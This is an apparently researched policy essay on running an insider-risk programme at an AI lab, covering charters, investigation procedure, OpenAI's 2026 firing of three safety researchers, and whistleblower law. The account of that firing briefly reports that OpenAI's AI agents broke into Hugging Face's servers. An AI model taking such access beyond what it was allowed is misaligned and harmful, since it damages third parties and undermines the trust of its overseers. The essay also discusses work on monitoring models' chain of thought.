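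If security and the research leads still disagree about a control, they can try it on one team. Suppose security wants researchers to request access before opening the training methods repository, and the leads expect long delays. They agree beforehand that a six-week trial with a team of 60 will have failed if more than 5% of requests take over an hour. The team makes 200 requests. The system approves 180 immediately, a person approves 16 within the hour, and the other four (2%) wait until morning. The control passes, but all four delays involved faults at night, so the two sides agree that engineers on call can approve their own access and explain it the next day.

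Thefts are so rare that a trial like this can measure inconvenience but not security. Approvers may also answer faster than usual while they know someone is timing them, so Larch should check the delays again a few months later.

The result is a written charter that sets out what the programme may do and how the lab can change it. A lab can agree one faster than Harvard did by immediately introducing the controls that nobody disputes, such as logging access to the weights, and giving the two sides six weeks to settle the rest.

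### Who takes part and what they can block

Lawyers, HR and ordinary researchers should join security and research leads in agreeing the programme. Lawyers have to check that the controls are legal, and HR will have to deal with any discipline that follows. Ordinary researchers should be included because a research lead is a manager and may not know what her team is afraid to tell her.

Consultation gives people little influence if nobody has to act on what they say. According to the October 2025 minutes, California's Senate has only an advisory role in decisions about IT. Larch could instead give each group a limited right to block certain decisions.

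| Participant | Can block | Cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| Security lead | Removal of the minimum controls on model weights | Limits on how the lab uses its records |
| Research leads | Extension of a disputed control beyond its trial | Logging of the weight store, or any investigation |
| Legal | Anything unlawful | A promise to staff merely because it is specific |
| Human resources | Disciplinary use of records outside the charter | Security's use of the agreed logs |
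| Staff representatives | New uses of existing records | Individual investigations |

If a block leads to deadlock, the chief executive decides within two weeks and gives written reasons, and the board receives both sides' arguments. The chief executive should not be able to overrule Legal on whether something is lawful. In Germany, a works council would have stronger rights than the staff representatives in the table.

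Staff should preferably elect their representatives. Volunteers are quicker to find, but they may be unusually keen on security or unusually hostile to it, and colleagues can't remove them. There should also be more than one representative. According to the UC Academic Senate's December *Meeting Minutes* (2025), professors in Los Angeles complained that administrative committees would invite a single faculty member and count that as consulting the faculty. They asked for an "academic impact statement" with each new policy, similar to what research leads would provide here.

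Representatives will hear things they can't repeat. Ilya Brookwell, who chaired the Senate's computing committee, attended a briefing about an attack on the university and then struggled to inform other professors without revealing confidential details. A representative in that position may seem to have joined the other side. Larch can reduce the problem by ending each meeting with an agreed summary that everyone present may share.

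### Terms of the charter

Harvard's rules for searching people's email and files are the most detailed precedent for a charter. According to Harvard University's *Report of the Electronic Communications Policy Task Force* (2014), the 16-member task force that drafted them included faculty and administrators from every graduate school and consulted about 500 people. Clarida and Hashmi reported in *Corporation Approves New Policy for Searches of Electronic Communications* that the university's governing body adopted the draft with mostly minor changes.

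#### Purposes and forbidden uses

The draft of Harvard University's *Policy on Access to Electronic Information* (2014) permits searches to protect and maintain systems, keep work going when an employee is away, address safety threats, answer legal demands and investigate misconduct. It also permits searches for unlisted "comparable reasons". The task force admitted that internal investigations are a "potentially self-justifying" purpose, since officials can describe almost any search as part of one. It relied on the policy's other rules to prevent abuse.

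An insider risk programme has a narrower job, so Larch can use a closed list of purposes. The programme may protect the weights and restricted repositories, respond to intrusions, investigate specific evidence of serious wrongdoing and answer legal demands. Adding a purpose requires amending the charter.

Harvard's exemption for protecting systems would be dangerous for a lab to copy. It lets technical staff carry out routine protection without separate approval, and a security team could describe nearly all insider monitoring as routine protection. Larch's charter should exempt only the automated logging and alert review that it names.

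The charter should forbid using security records to rate performance, set pay or identify critics of management. It should also keep alert counts out of research leads' bonuses, because a lead who loses money when her team reports a mistake has a reason to discourage reporting. A lab might still be tempted to link pay to compliance, as California's order did for unit heads.

#### Approval to read content

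Harvard does not routinely monitor the content of messages and files, although software scans them for threats such as viruses, according to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In a misconduct case, the dean of a professor's faculty must approve any search of that professor's messages. Before technical staff carry out the search, they must check that the request came from an authorised person outside IT. An improper search therefore needs at least two people to go along with it. Officials also need a new approval for each situation.

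The task force recommended searching for particular items, using dates and keywords, and having a second person check whether a narrower search would do. It also wanted a strong presumption that the university would tell people about searches of their accounts, usually after copying the data but before searching it. Harvard had long done this in cases of research misconduct. The policy lets an approver delay notice if it might compromise an investigation, or withhold it, but the approver must record the reasons.

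Some University of California campuses have stricter rules. At UC San Diego, officials who authorise searches without consent can't delegate that authority further. UC Santa Cruz requires officials to consult campus lawyers before withholding notice from the person affected. Larch could give its approver one named deputy and bar both from delegating the decision. Otherwise, busy executives may gradually leave it to whoever handles the paperwork.

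#### Executives

The charter should apply the same logs, alert rules and limits on reading content to executives as to everyone else, and state who approves a search of an executive's messages. Harvard's draft gives deans authority over searches of their faculty but does not say who would approve a search of a dean's own account. At Larch, a designated board member could decide on these searches, and nobody should be able to approve or refuse a search of their own messages.

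#### Exceptions

Some projects won't be able to follow a general rule. For example, monitoring software may crash an unusual computing cluster that a team is testing. California's professors had a similar worry about their old instruments. California decides exceptions case by case, with either a committee or one person assessing the risk, but the minutes mention no deadline. Without a deadline, a security team can block a request by not answering it.

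Larch could require the security team to answer each request within two working days. If the team misses the deadline, a request about an ordinary system takes effect for 30 days, while a request about the weight store goes to the chief executive. This gives the security team a reason to answer promptly, without letting anyone weaken the protection of the weights by waiting.

#### Expiry

Harvard amended its policy in October 2023, more than nine years after adopting it, and a working group spent six months on the proposals. Monitoring software changes too fast for a lab to wait nine years to revise its policy. Larch's charter could expire after 12 months, which would force the two sides to meet again even if neither had complained.

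If the charter has an expiry date, research leads can end controls they dislike by refusing to renew it. To prevent this, logging of the weights and restricted repositories should continue during talks, with all the charter's limits still in force. Disputed controls would lapse unless both sides renewed them.

#### Independent review

Harvard's oversight committee reviews searches after they happen and reports publicly. The task force considered requiring the committee's approval beforehand, but decided this would be too cumbersome because the hardest decisions are often urgent. It expected officials to be careful if they knew the committee would review their decisions. After an emailed bomb threat, the committee examined the university's response and concluded that the rules had not caused undue delay (Harvard University's *Electronic Communications Policy Oversight Committee*).

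Later review can't undo the reading of a private message, and once investigators have copied the evidence, a theft inquiry is seldom as urgent as a bomb threat. Larch can therefore copy data immediately, but require its approver's consent before anyone reads it and have a committee check the decision afterwards. The committee could include two elected researchers, an outside lawyer and someone with security experience who doesn't work on the programme.

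The committee will also need administrative support and a fixed calendar. Harvard's committee once convened late because of staff turnover, and a lab with faster turnover could easily let its own lapse.

When Harvard researchers covertly photographed students in lecture halls to study attendance, the university's committee concluded that this did not count as access to a user's "electronic information" (Harvard Magazine's *Harvard measures on classroom privacy* (2015)). That left one of the more intrusive kinds of monitoring on campus outside its remit. Larch's charter should cover all monitoring of staff, whether by software, cameras or other means.

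Harvard's draft says that it gives nobody a right to sue if the university breaks the rules. Larch's lawyers will probably want the same sentence. If they get it, staff will depend even more on the committee and its published reports.

### Official guidance and the labs' own terms

Official guidance supports only part of this arrangement. A lab could reasonably count research leads among the operational experts CISA wants on insider risk teams. The ICO goes further and advises employers to ask workers for their views. Neither body's advice gives researchers a right to block anything.

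It is unclear whether any AI lab has agreed comparable terms with its researchers. OpenAI's advertisements for insider risk staff do not mention any, but job advertisements would not normally describe such an agreement, and a lab could keep its charter internal. Publishing the charter would help researchers choosing between labs.

### Reasons to distrust the negotiation

Research leaders may give up security for speed, and some OpenAI employees believed this was happening at their company. The Reuters story carried by NDTV adds that extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The employees may have seen only part of what the company was doing, but leaders under this commercial pressure are not neutral judges of a control that delays a product.

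Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe a similar trade-off for companies. They studied seven American security schemes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and considered what would happen if AI developers ran their own certification scheme. They thought developers might comply more faithfully with rules they had helped to write, and that those rules would suit their work better but be more lenient. These judgements come from case studies and interviews, not measurements, and they concern companies. Research leads who write their own controls would still face the same temptation to be lenient.

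Larch can limit the damage by deciding in advance which controls are not negotiable. Research leads can change how a control on the weights works, but not remove it. Sending disputes to the board may not be enough, since OpenAI's board also heard employees' concerns. An outside security expert should review the charter once a year and tell the board which controls the lab rejected, who objected to them and what risk remains.

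A leader may also be the insider. Someone who wants to steal a training method could use the negotiation to learn which systems the lab watches, or argue for leaving a particular repository out. The negotiators should therefore discuss only kinds of monitoring, and the security team should keep detection rules and alert thresholds to itself. If one lead's separate ranking also places a repository far lower than everyone else's, somebody should ask why, though the reason will usually be an honest difference of opinion.

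Consultation can also become a formality when one side can go ahead without the other's agreement, because that side loses nothing by missing a meeting. In February 2026, the university's technology leaders were due to meet California's computing committee but pulled out at the last minute, so the discussion did not happen (UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)). One cancelled meeting proves little, but Williams had assured the Senate the previous July that going ahead with the software would not reduce "meaningful consultation".

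At Larch, the right to block would give both sides a reason to attend. The lab could also record what each negotiation changed. If all of security's proposed controls go through unchanged year after year, either the first proposals are very good or the two sides aren't really negotiating.

### Measuring whether the arrangement works

Harvard's committee has published unusually detailed counts of searches. These are the figures for its first five fiscal years.

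| Fiscal year | Legal demands and lawsuits | Covering for absent staff | Misconduct | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 32 |
| 2015 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 23 |
| 2016 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 12 | 51 |
| 2017 | 32 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 51 |
| 2018 | 31 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 39 |

A professor worried about snooping could learn from this that only 30 of the 196 searches over the five years concerned misconduct, at a university whose email systems served more than 65,000 people. But counts can mislead. The total more than doubled in 2016, and the committee thought this was probably because of better record-keeping, not more searching. Harvard reported 124 requests in 2023, but that figure may include requests only to preserve data, so it is not clearly comparable with the earlier ones.

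The counts also don't show what the searches found, so the table would look the same if all eight misconduct searches in 2014 had concerned innocent people. Larch should publish the number of alerts, how many were false alarms, and how many led to action. If it reported 12 alerts in a year, 11 of them false, each of its 2,000 staff could see that they had less than a 1% chance of being the subject of an alert that year, and that any alert was probably a mistake.

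California requires its campuses to publish how many requests officials made to search communications without consent and how many they approved, according to UC Santa Barbara. The difference is the number of refusals. A lab should publish both figures too, but it will have few requests, so a year without refusals is weak evidence that the approver is careless. An approver who refuses one request in five on average would still approve ten in a row about 11% of the time.

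For the exception process, Larch can publish the number of requests, the typical wait and how many missed the deadline. It should give all these figures only for the whole company, because if a small office's figures showed a single search, colleagues could work out who was involved.

#### An anonymous survey

None of these counts would show that researchers had become more cautious. Larch can test for this by asking all staff the same few questions anonymously before the programme starts and again six months later. One question could be whether they would raise a concern about a project with senior management.

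Suppose 400 people answer in each round, and the share who say yes falls from 80% to 72%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a different 400 people might have answered differently. The standard error of the change, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents. Here it is about 3 points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed fall, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. Willingness to speak up has probably fallen, but Larch can't tell whether the fall is slight or serious.

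In a team of 60, the same 8-point fall would mean about five fewer people said yes. The standard error is nearly 8 points, and the interval runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 7, so the team may have become much more fearful or not changed at all. Larch would need about 220 respondents in each round to clearly distinguish an 8-point fall from chance.

The calculation assumes the people who answer are typical. If those who trust the lab least stop filling in surveys, the result could improve while trust falls, so Larch should also publish the response rate. Linking each person's two answers would make the estimate more precise, but staff might then doubt that the survey was anonymous.

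Even a clear fall might have a cause other than monitoring, such as Larch dismissing a popular researcher or delaying a bonus in the same six months. Larch could compare monitored and unmonitored teams if it introduced the programme in some teams before others. Suppose willingness falls by 8 points in the monitored teams and by 2 points elsewhere, with 200 respondents in each group in each round. The 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so Larch could reliably detect only a large effect.

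The charter can specify in advance what happens after a bad result. For example, if the interval for the company-wide change lies entirely below zero, the two sides must review the newest controls within a month, even if no one can prove they caused the decline. For a team of 60, the staff representatives will learn more by asking people what they have stopped doing since the programme began.

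## Investigating a named researcher

An alert or an access request takes up a few minutes of an honest researcher's time, but an investigation can lead to her losing her job. Alfozan has a judge and defence lawyers to test the case against him, whereas a researcher whose lab suspects her of mishandling information mostly depends on the lab's own procedure. In most of the United States, her employer can dismiss her without giving a reason. British employers have less freedom. Under the code of practice from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, they should investigate, put the allegation in writing, hear the employee's side and offer an appeal. Where practicable, the person who investigates should not also make the decision. An American lab can choose to follow the same steps.

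### From a news story to a decision

Suppose a news site publishes details of a training method that Larch AI keeps in its restricted repository. The story justifies an investigation because it is a specific event that anyone can check. Before treating it as a leak, Larch should have a researcher who knows the method mark the sentences that could only have come from inside the company, since reporters also guess, read published papers and talk to suppliers. An investigation starts badly if it begins with a person instead of an event. A security chief who already finds a researcher troublesome may use the leak as an excuse to investigate her. Larch can check for this by asking whether it would open the same inquiry if the evidence pointed to someone management liked.

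The charter's approver then signs a page stating the event, the question investigators must answer, the records they may read and the date their permission ends. If the only instruction is "investigate the leak", investigators can do almost anything. An approver embarrassed by the leak may have a personal interest in the outcome, so the deputy should decide instead.

The investigators are trying to find out who gave the method to the news site. They will come across other things along the way, such as an engineer's complaints about her manager, and should leave them alone. If they find something as serious as weights copied to a home computer, they should get a new approval and treat it as a separate allegation. Without these limits, investigators who can't find the leaker may start looking for anything their suspects have done wrong. They would usually find something, since most people who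 work fast have broken some minor rule about handling documents.

Investigators next copy the relevant logs before they expire. For each copy, they record who has handled it and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. People who suspect someone tend to save whatever supports the suspicion, so Larch should also preserve anything that might clear the researcher, such as an email in which her manager allowed her to share a document. She can't retrieve that email herself once the lab closes her accounts, so she or her lawyer should be able to ask for it.

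At the interview, investigators should tell her whether she is a suspect or a witness, which event they are asking about and which rule may apply. Larch should let her bring someone with her and correct the notes afterwards. At least one interviewer should understand her work, because an investigator who doesn't know that her job includes sending test results to outsiders may mistake her description of routine work for a confession.

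Someone who has spent six weeks building a case will find it hard to drop, so a different person should decide it. At Larch, this could be a senior manager from another department who reads the whole file, including the researcher's reply, before hearing the investigators' theory. The manager has to settle whether she did it, whether she could have known the rule, and how the lab treated others who did the same. The standard of proof also matters, because if Larch dismisses people whenever guilt seems slightly more likely than innocence, nearly half of those it dismisses in the closest cases will be innocent, even if it judges the odds accurately. Using an unapproved app is also a separate offence from leaking a secret, and doesn't prove a leak.

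The written reasons should identify the information, the rule, the date and the main evidence. A phrase such as "loss of trust" describes the employer's state of mind and gives the employee nothing to answer. Lawyers often prefer a short letter because a dismissed employee can use a detailed one in court. That is a drawback for the lab, but writing the reasons in detail also makes the decision-maker check that the evidence supports them.

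An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the case and take perhaps two weeks. Larch can suspend the researcher on full pay and remove her access in the meantime, so waiting doesn't endanger its secrets. If the lab has already announced the dismissal, an appeal is unlikely to succeed, because reversing the decision would embarrass the people who made it.

When colleagues notice that she has gone, Larch can usually tell them what kind of rule she broke and which similar conduct it still allows. Telling them too much may ruin the reputation of someone who later wins her appeal. But if Larch says nothing, they will guess the reason from what they know of her, and if she was best known for criticising the company, they may conclude that criticism is dangerous.

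### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Much of the dispute concerns their contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. In the summer of 2026 he drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid new designs that reason at length without writing down their steps. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub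 Pachocki, and by August he and others at the company had written a similar proposal. He says the company authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak had another reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the break-in, and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

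On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki publicly called the report "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak.

Security investigators then called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal conversations with him. They apparently thought the researchers had given secrets to Greenblatt, who had passed them to the reporters. Security officers saw on the phones that some of the three had set these chats to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information.

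About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October, which would put the phone examinations at around 24 September. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

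Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported critics' alarm the same day. OpenAI's first statement did not name the researchers but said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he told the Journal that it cited his contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake in September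 and reported it immediately. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of The Information's story. They said they had followed the working norms of the time, and that if people could now be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, nobody at OpenAI knew where the limits were. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. OpenAI's leaders had seen the letter before it was published. In a memo the day before, a research leader told staff that the company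 strongly agreed with its recommendations, which included working with outside auditors and making sure models can still be monitored.

OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. It did not identify the information, the policies or the further breach, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report published by Scripps News, also noted that the company gave no more specific reasons.

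OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages basic good practice. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In late November, thezvi could still describe the stated reason only as "some form of inappropriate sharing of information" (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

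Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three former employees say the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

### What is known about each step

| Step | Reported | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
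| Trigger | The Information's story about Astra | Which details in it OpenAI considered secret |
| Authorisation | An official told staff about the inquiry | Who approved it, and who approved examining phones |
| Scope | Investigators asked about Signal chats with Greenblatt | What limits they had, and whether these changed |
| Evidence | Some chats had disappearing messages | What else investigators found, copied or kept |
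| Interview | Security met the three about a week before dismissing them | Whether they heard a specific allegation and could answer it |
| Decision | The head of safety met Korbak | Who decided, and how sure they had to be |
| Written reasons | The three say they received none | Which information and policies were involved |
| Appeal | The three wrote to oversight bodies after their dismissal | Whether OpenAI offered an appeal |
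| Colleagues | OpenAI sent staff a memo and published a statement | What else it told them |

The two accounts may contradict each other less than they seem. Balesni could believe that he had removed every secret from what he sent Greenblatt, while OpenAI considers something in it confidential. In that case nobody is lying, and the dispute is about what he was allowed to share and whether OpenAI had made that clear. But OpenAI says the breach went beyond what the letter described, so there may be something more serious that outsiders don't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

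The inquiry also seems to have changed focus. Investigators began by trying to find out who had told The Information about Astra. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information but did not accuse any of them of being the site's source. Investigators may have found a separate breach serious enough for dismissal, or they may have failed to find the leaker and punished something smaller. If OpenAI kept a written record of the inquiry's scope, its oversight bodies could find out which happened.

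There are good arguments for OpenAI's public silence. A full account could reveal the design it was trying to protect, or damage the researchers' prospects. Even thezvi, who doubts the company's explanation, accepts that it might have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to share more. But reasons to keep the details from the public don't explain why the three would not each have received a private letter. If they had then published it, any harm to their privacy would have been their own choice. OpenAI could have left technical secrets out of the letter and still told them which message or document it objected to.

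Telling a researcher the specific allegation carries a risk for the employer. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action it had fired him for. He answered that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI's explanation made the company look worse, in thezvi's view, but it also gave Aschenbrenner a charge he could dispute.

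### Using AI to trace a leak

Leak inquiries usually start with a list of people who had the information, and AI can produce one quickly. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories into a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool finds files or channels containing the published details and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* attributes this account to a report in The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or used the tool in the Astra inquiry.

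A language model has an advantage over a keyword search because it can match a reporter's plain description to an internal document that uses different words. It can also find too many matches, because a dozen documents about one project may all describe the same idea, each with its own set of readers.

Suppose the tool finds the right document and the logs show that 40 people opened it. If one of them was the leaker and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 2.5% chance of being that person. A list of everyone who could have opened the document would be longer and would narrow the search even less.

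Further evidence helps only if it is more common among leakers than among honest colleagues. Suppose 90% of leakers use disappearing messages, but 45% of honest researchers do too. Finding disappearing messages on one candidate's phone would raise the chance that she was the leaker only from 2.5% to about 5%, because about 18 of the 39 innocent candidates would also use them.

Contact with a suspected recipient would narrow the list more if few people knew him. If only ten of the 40 knew him, and the leaker must have been one of them, each of the ten would have a 10% chance of being the leaker. But such contact is weak evidence against someone whose job required it, and Korbak's job was to deal with METR, which had hired Greenblatt.

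The leaker may not be on the list. Someone could have heard about the method in a meeting, read a forwarded copy or got a summary from an AI assistant without opening the file. Comparing lists can also mislead investigators. Suppose one detail in the story matches a document that 40 people opened, a second matches a document that 30 people opened, and eight people opened both. Investigators who concentrate on those eight may be investigating only innocent people, because the reporter could have had two sources who each read only one of the documents.

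Larch could test such a tool on news stories whose sources it already knows. If a reporter wrote a story entirely from court filings and the tool still lists 25 employees, investigators will see how easily it produces suspects. They should use its results only to decide which records to check next.

Larch would also have to limit what the tool can read. Searching every employee's Slack messages and email to investigate one event subjects the whole staff to a search, even if no human reads most of the results. The tool could begin with the restricted documents and their access logs. If investigators still had to search messages, they would need the approver's permission for particular accounts and dates, and the tool should skip messages to lawyers and regulators.

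### Asking to see a personal phone

Company logs can't show what someone wrote on her own phone, so investigators may ask to see the phone. It isn't publicly known what OpenAI told the three researchers would happen if they refused. Someone being questioned by security investigators may reasonably fear that she will lose her job or look guilty if she refuses. If she agrees under that pressure, her consent is barely voluntary.

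In California, where OpenAI is based, section 980 of the Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask employees to disclose personal social media, which it defines to include text messages. As an exception, an employer may request material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, provided it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The section protects employees from dismissal for refusing a request only if the request breaks its rules. Whether OpenAI's requests fell within the exception depends partly on what it had reason to believe about each of the three, which it hasn't disclosed.

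Even a lawful search can reveal far more than the investigators need. To reach one Signal chat, they may have to scroll past the names of the researcher's doctor, her lawyer and a friend who is applying to work at the lab. The chat also contains messages from someone who probably never agreed to let the lab read them. In the OpenAI case, that person was an outside safety researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the company.

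Larch should try company records first, and ask for messages on a personal phone only with the approver's written permission. The request should name the contact and the dates, and give the researcher a day to take legal advice. She could show investigators the messages herself, or an independent lawyer could extract only those messages and return the phone. Larch should promise that it won't discipline her for refusing or treat the refusal as evidence, because honest people have many reasons to keep a phone private.

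This would let some guilty people delete evidence. Larch could ask her to keep the messages and turn off automatic deletion, but a thief could ignore the request. For a missing memo, the lab should accept that risk. If it suspects someone of stealing model weights, it can ask the police to seek a warrant for the phone.

Disappearing messages also cause problems for an innocent researcher, because she can't show what she sent. A lab can prevent much of this by telling staff which apps to use for work with outsiders and how long to keep the messages. Ignoring such a rule would be a breach whatever the messages contained, though it might deserve only a warning. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but it isn't publicly known whether it had told staff to avoid the app or to keep their messages.

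### Colleagues' fear

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues said much the same in their letter, and Wang warned on X that others could be next. These are second-hand reports from people who had just lost their jobs and were asking the company to change. The colleagues they describe have not spoken publicly, and according to thezvi, current staff did not comment on the dismissals. Fear could explain their silence, but so could loyalty or a reluctance to discuss a case they knew little about.

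Some former OpenAI employees reacted to the dismissals in a similar way. Pamela Mishkin wrote that people at any lab could lose their jobs at any moment. Girish Sastry accused the company of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Both know the company, but their reactions don't show what current staff think. OpenAI says that safety and research debates happen there every day and are often highly critical.

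Even so, the reports of fear are plausible. Before the dismissals, all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or criticised OpenAI. Wang had promoted a petition asking the US government to slow down AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. Balesni and Korbak had worked closely with outsiders. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for something else, but hasn't told the public what. Unless it has told its staff more, a researcher who signed the same petition and talks to the same evaluators can't tell whether she is doing whatever got them dismissed.

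## Protecting safety concerns and contact with outside evaluators

A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe does many of the things a leaker does. She reads other teams' test results to see whether they found the same fault, argues with the people who want to release the model, and may ask someone outside the lab whether she is right. OpenAI's former safety researchers say that since the company's dismissals in October 2026, colleagues no longer know which of these things they are allowed to do. A lab can remove much of the doubt by keeping its security team away from safety reports and by writing down how staff may talk to outside evaluators, the organisations it allows to test its models or examine its safety work.

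### How a search for leakers finds critics

Suppose 40 of Larch AI's 2,000 employees work on safety questions that require them to read other teams' files and talk regularly with outsiders. The security team looks for people who read files outside their own project, have objected to a recent decision and talk to outside researchers. Twenty of the 40 safety staff fit that description, as do about 20 of the other 1,960 employees (1%). Safety staff therefore make up half of the resulting list, despite being 2% of the company, even though nobody set out to look for them.

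Larch can shorten the list by ignoring opinions and friendships unless there is also evidence involving a protected file. That helps less after a real leak. If 40 people opened the leaked document, investigators will be tempted to start with people who had complained about the project, because a complaint looks like a motive. Sometimes they will be right, since someone who thinks her employer is hiding a danger has a reason to tell a reporter. The lab therefore can't exempt critics from investigation, but it can keep their complaints away from investigators. The FDA failed to do this when its search for a leak captured drafts of whistleblower complaints.

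### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after an internal investigation. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what he was supposed to have leaked. Two months later, thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed Aschenbrenner's own account, in which OpenAI fired him over both a brainstorming document he had shared and his 2023 memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration. He says he sent the memo to members of the board after a security incident, and that HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. He says the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than only warning him about the document.

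OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI's denial would be more convincing if, before the dismissal, someone independent had checked how the company had treated other people who shared similar documents.

A dispute over exit agreements began at about the same time. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to retreat from a policy that threatened to take back the stock options of those who didn't cooperate. In June, current and former OpenAI employees, along with one current and one former Google DeepMind employee, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of the signatories were anonymous. The letter, printed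 in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, asks AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It also asks them not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. A lab would find that last request hard to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

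In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could penalise staff for talking to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the documents. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that OpenAI had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents.

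The dispute matters for the last stage of an insider risk programme, when someone leaves. A lab has good reason to remind her that its training methods are still confidential. But if the reminder also forbids criticism, she may reasonably conclude that the company cares as much about its reputation as about its secrets. Larch's exit letter should cover only confidential information and state that departing employees can still criticise the company and report concerns to the authorities.

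### Who can report what, and to whom

The most specific American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strongest protections are for a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries from loss of control of a model, and some thefts of model weights.

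A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause for this belief but doesn't have to prove it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

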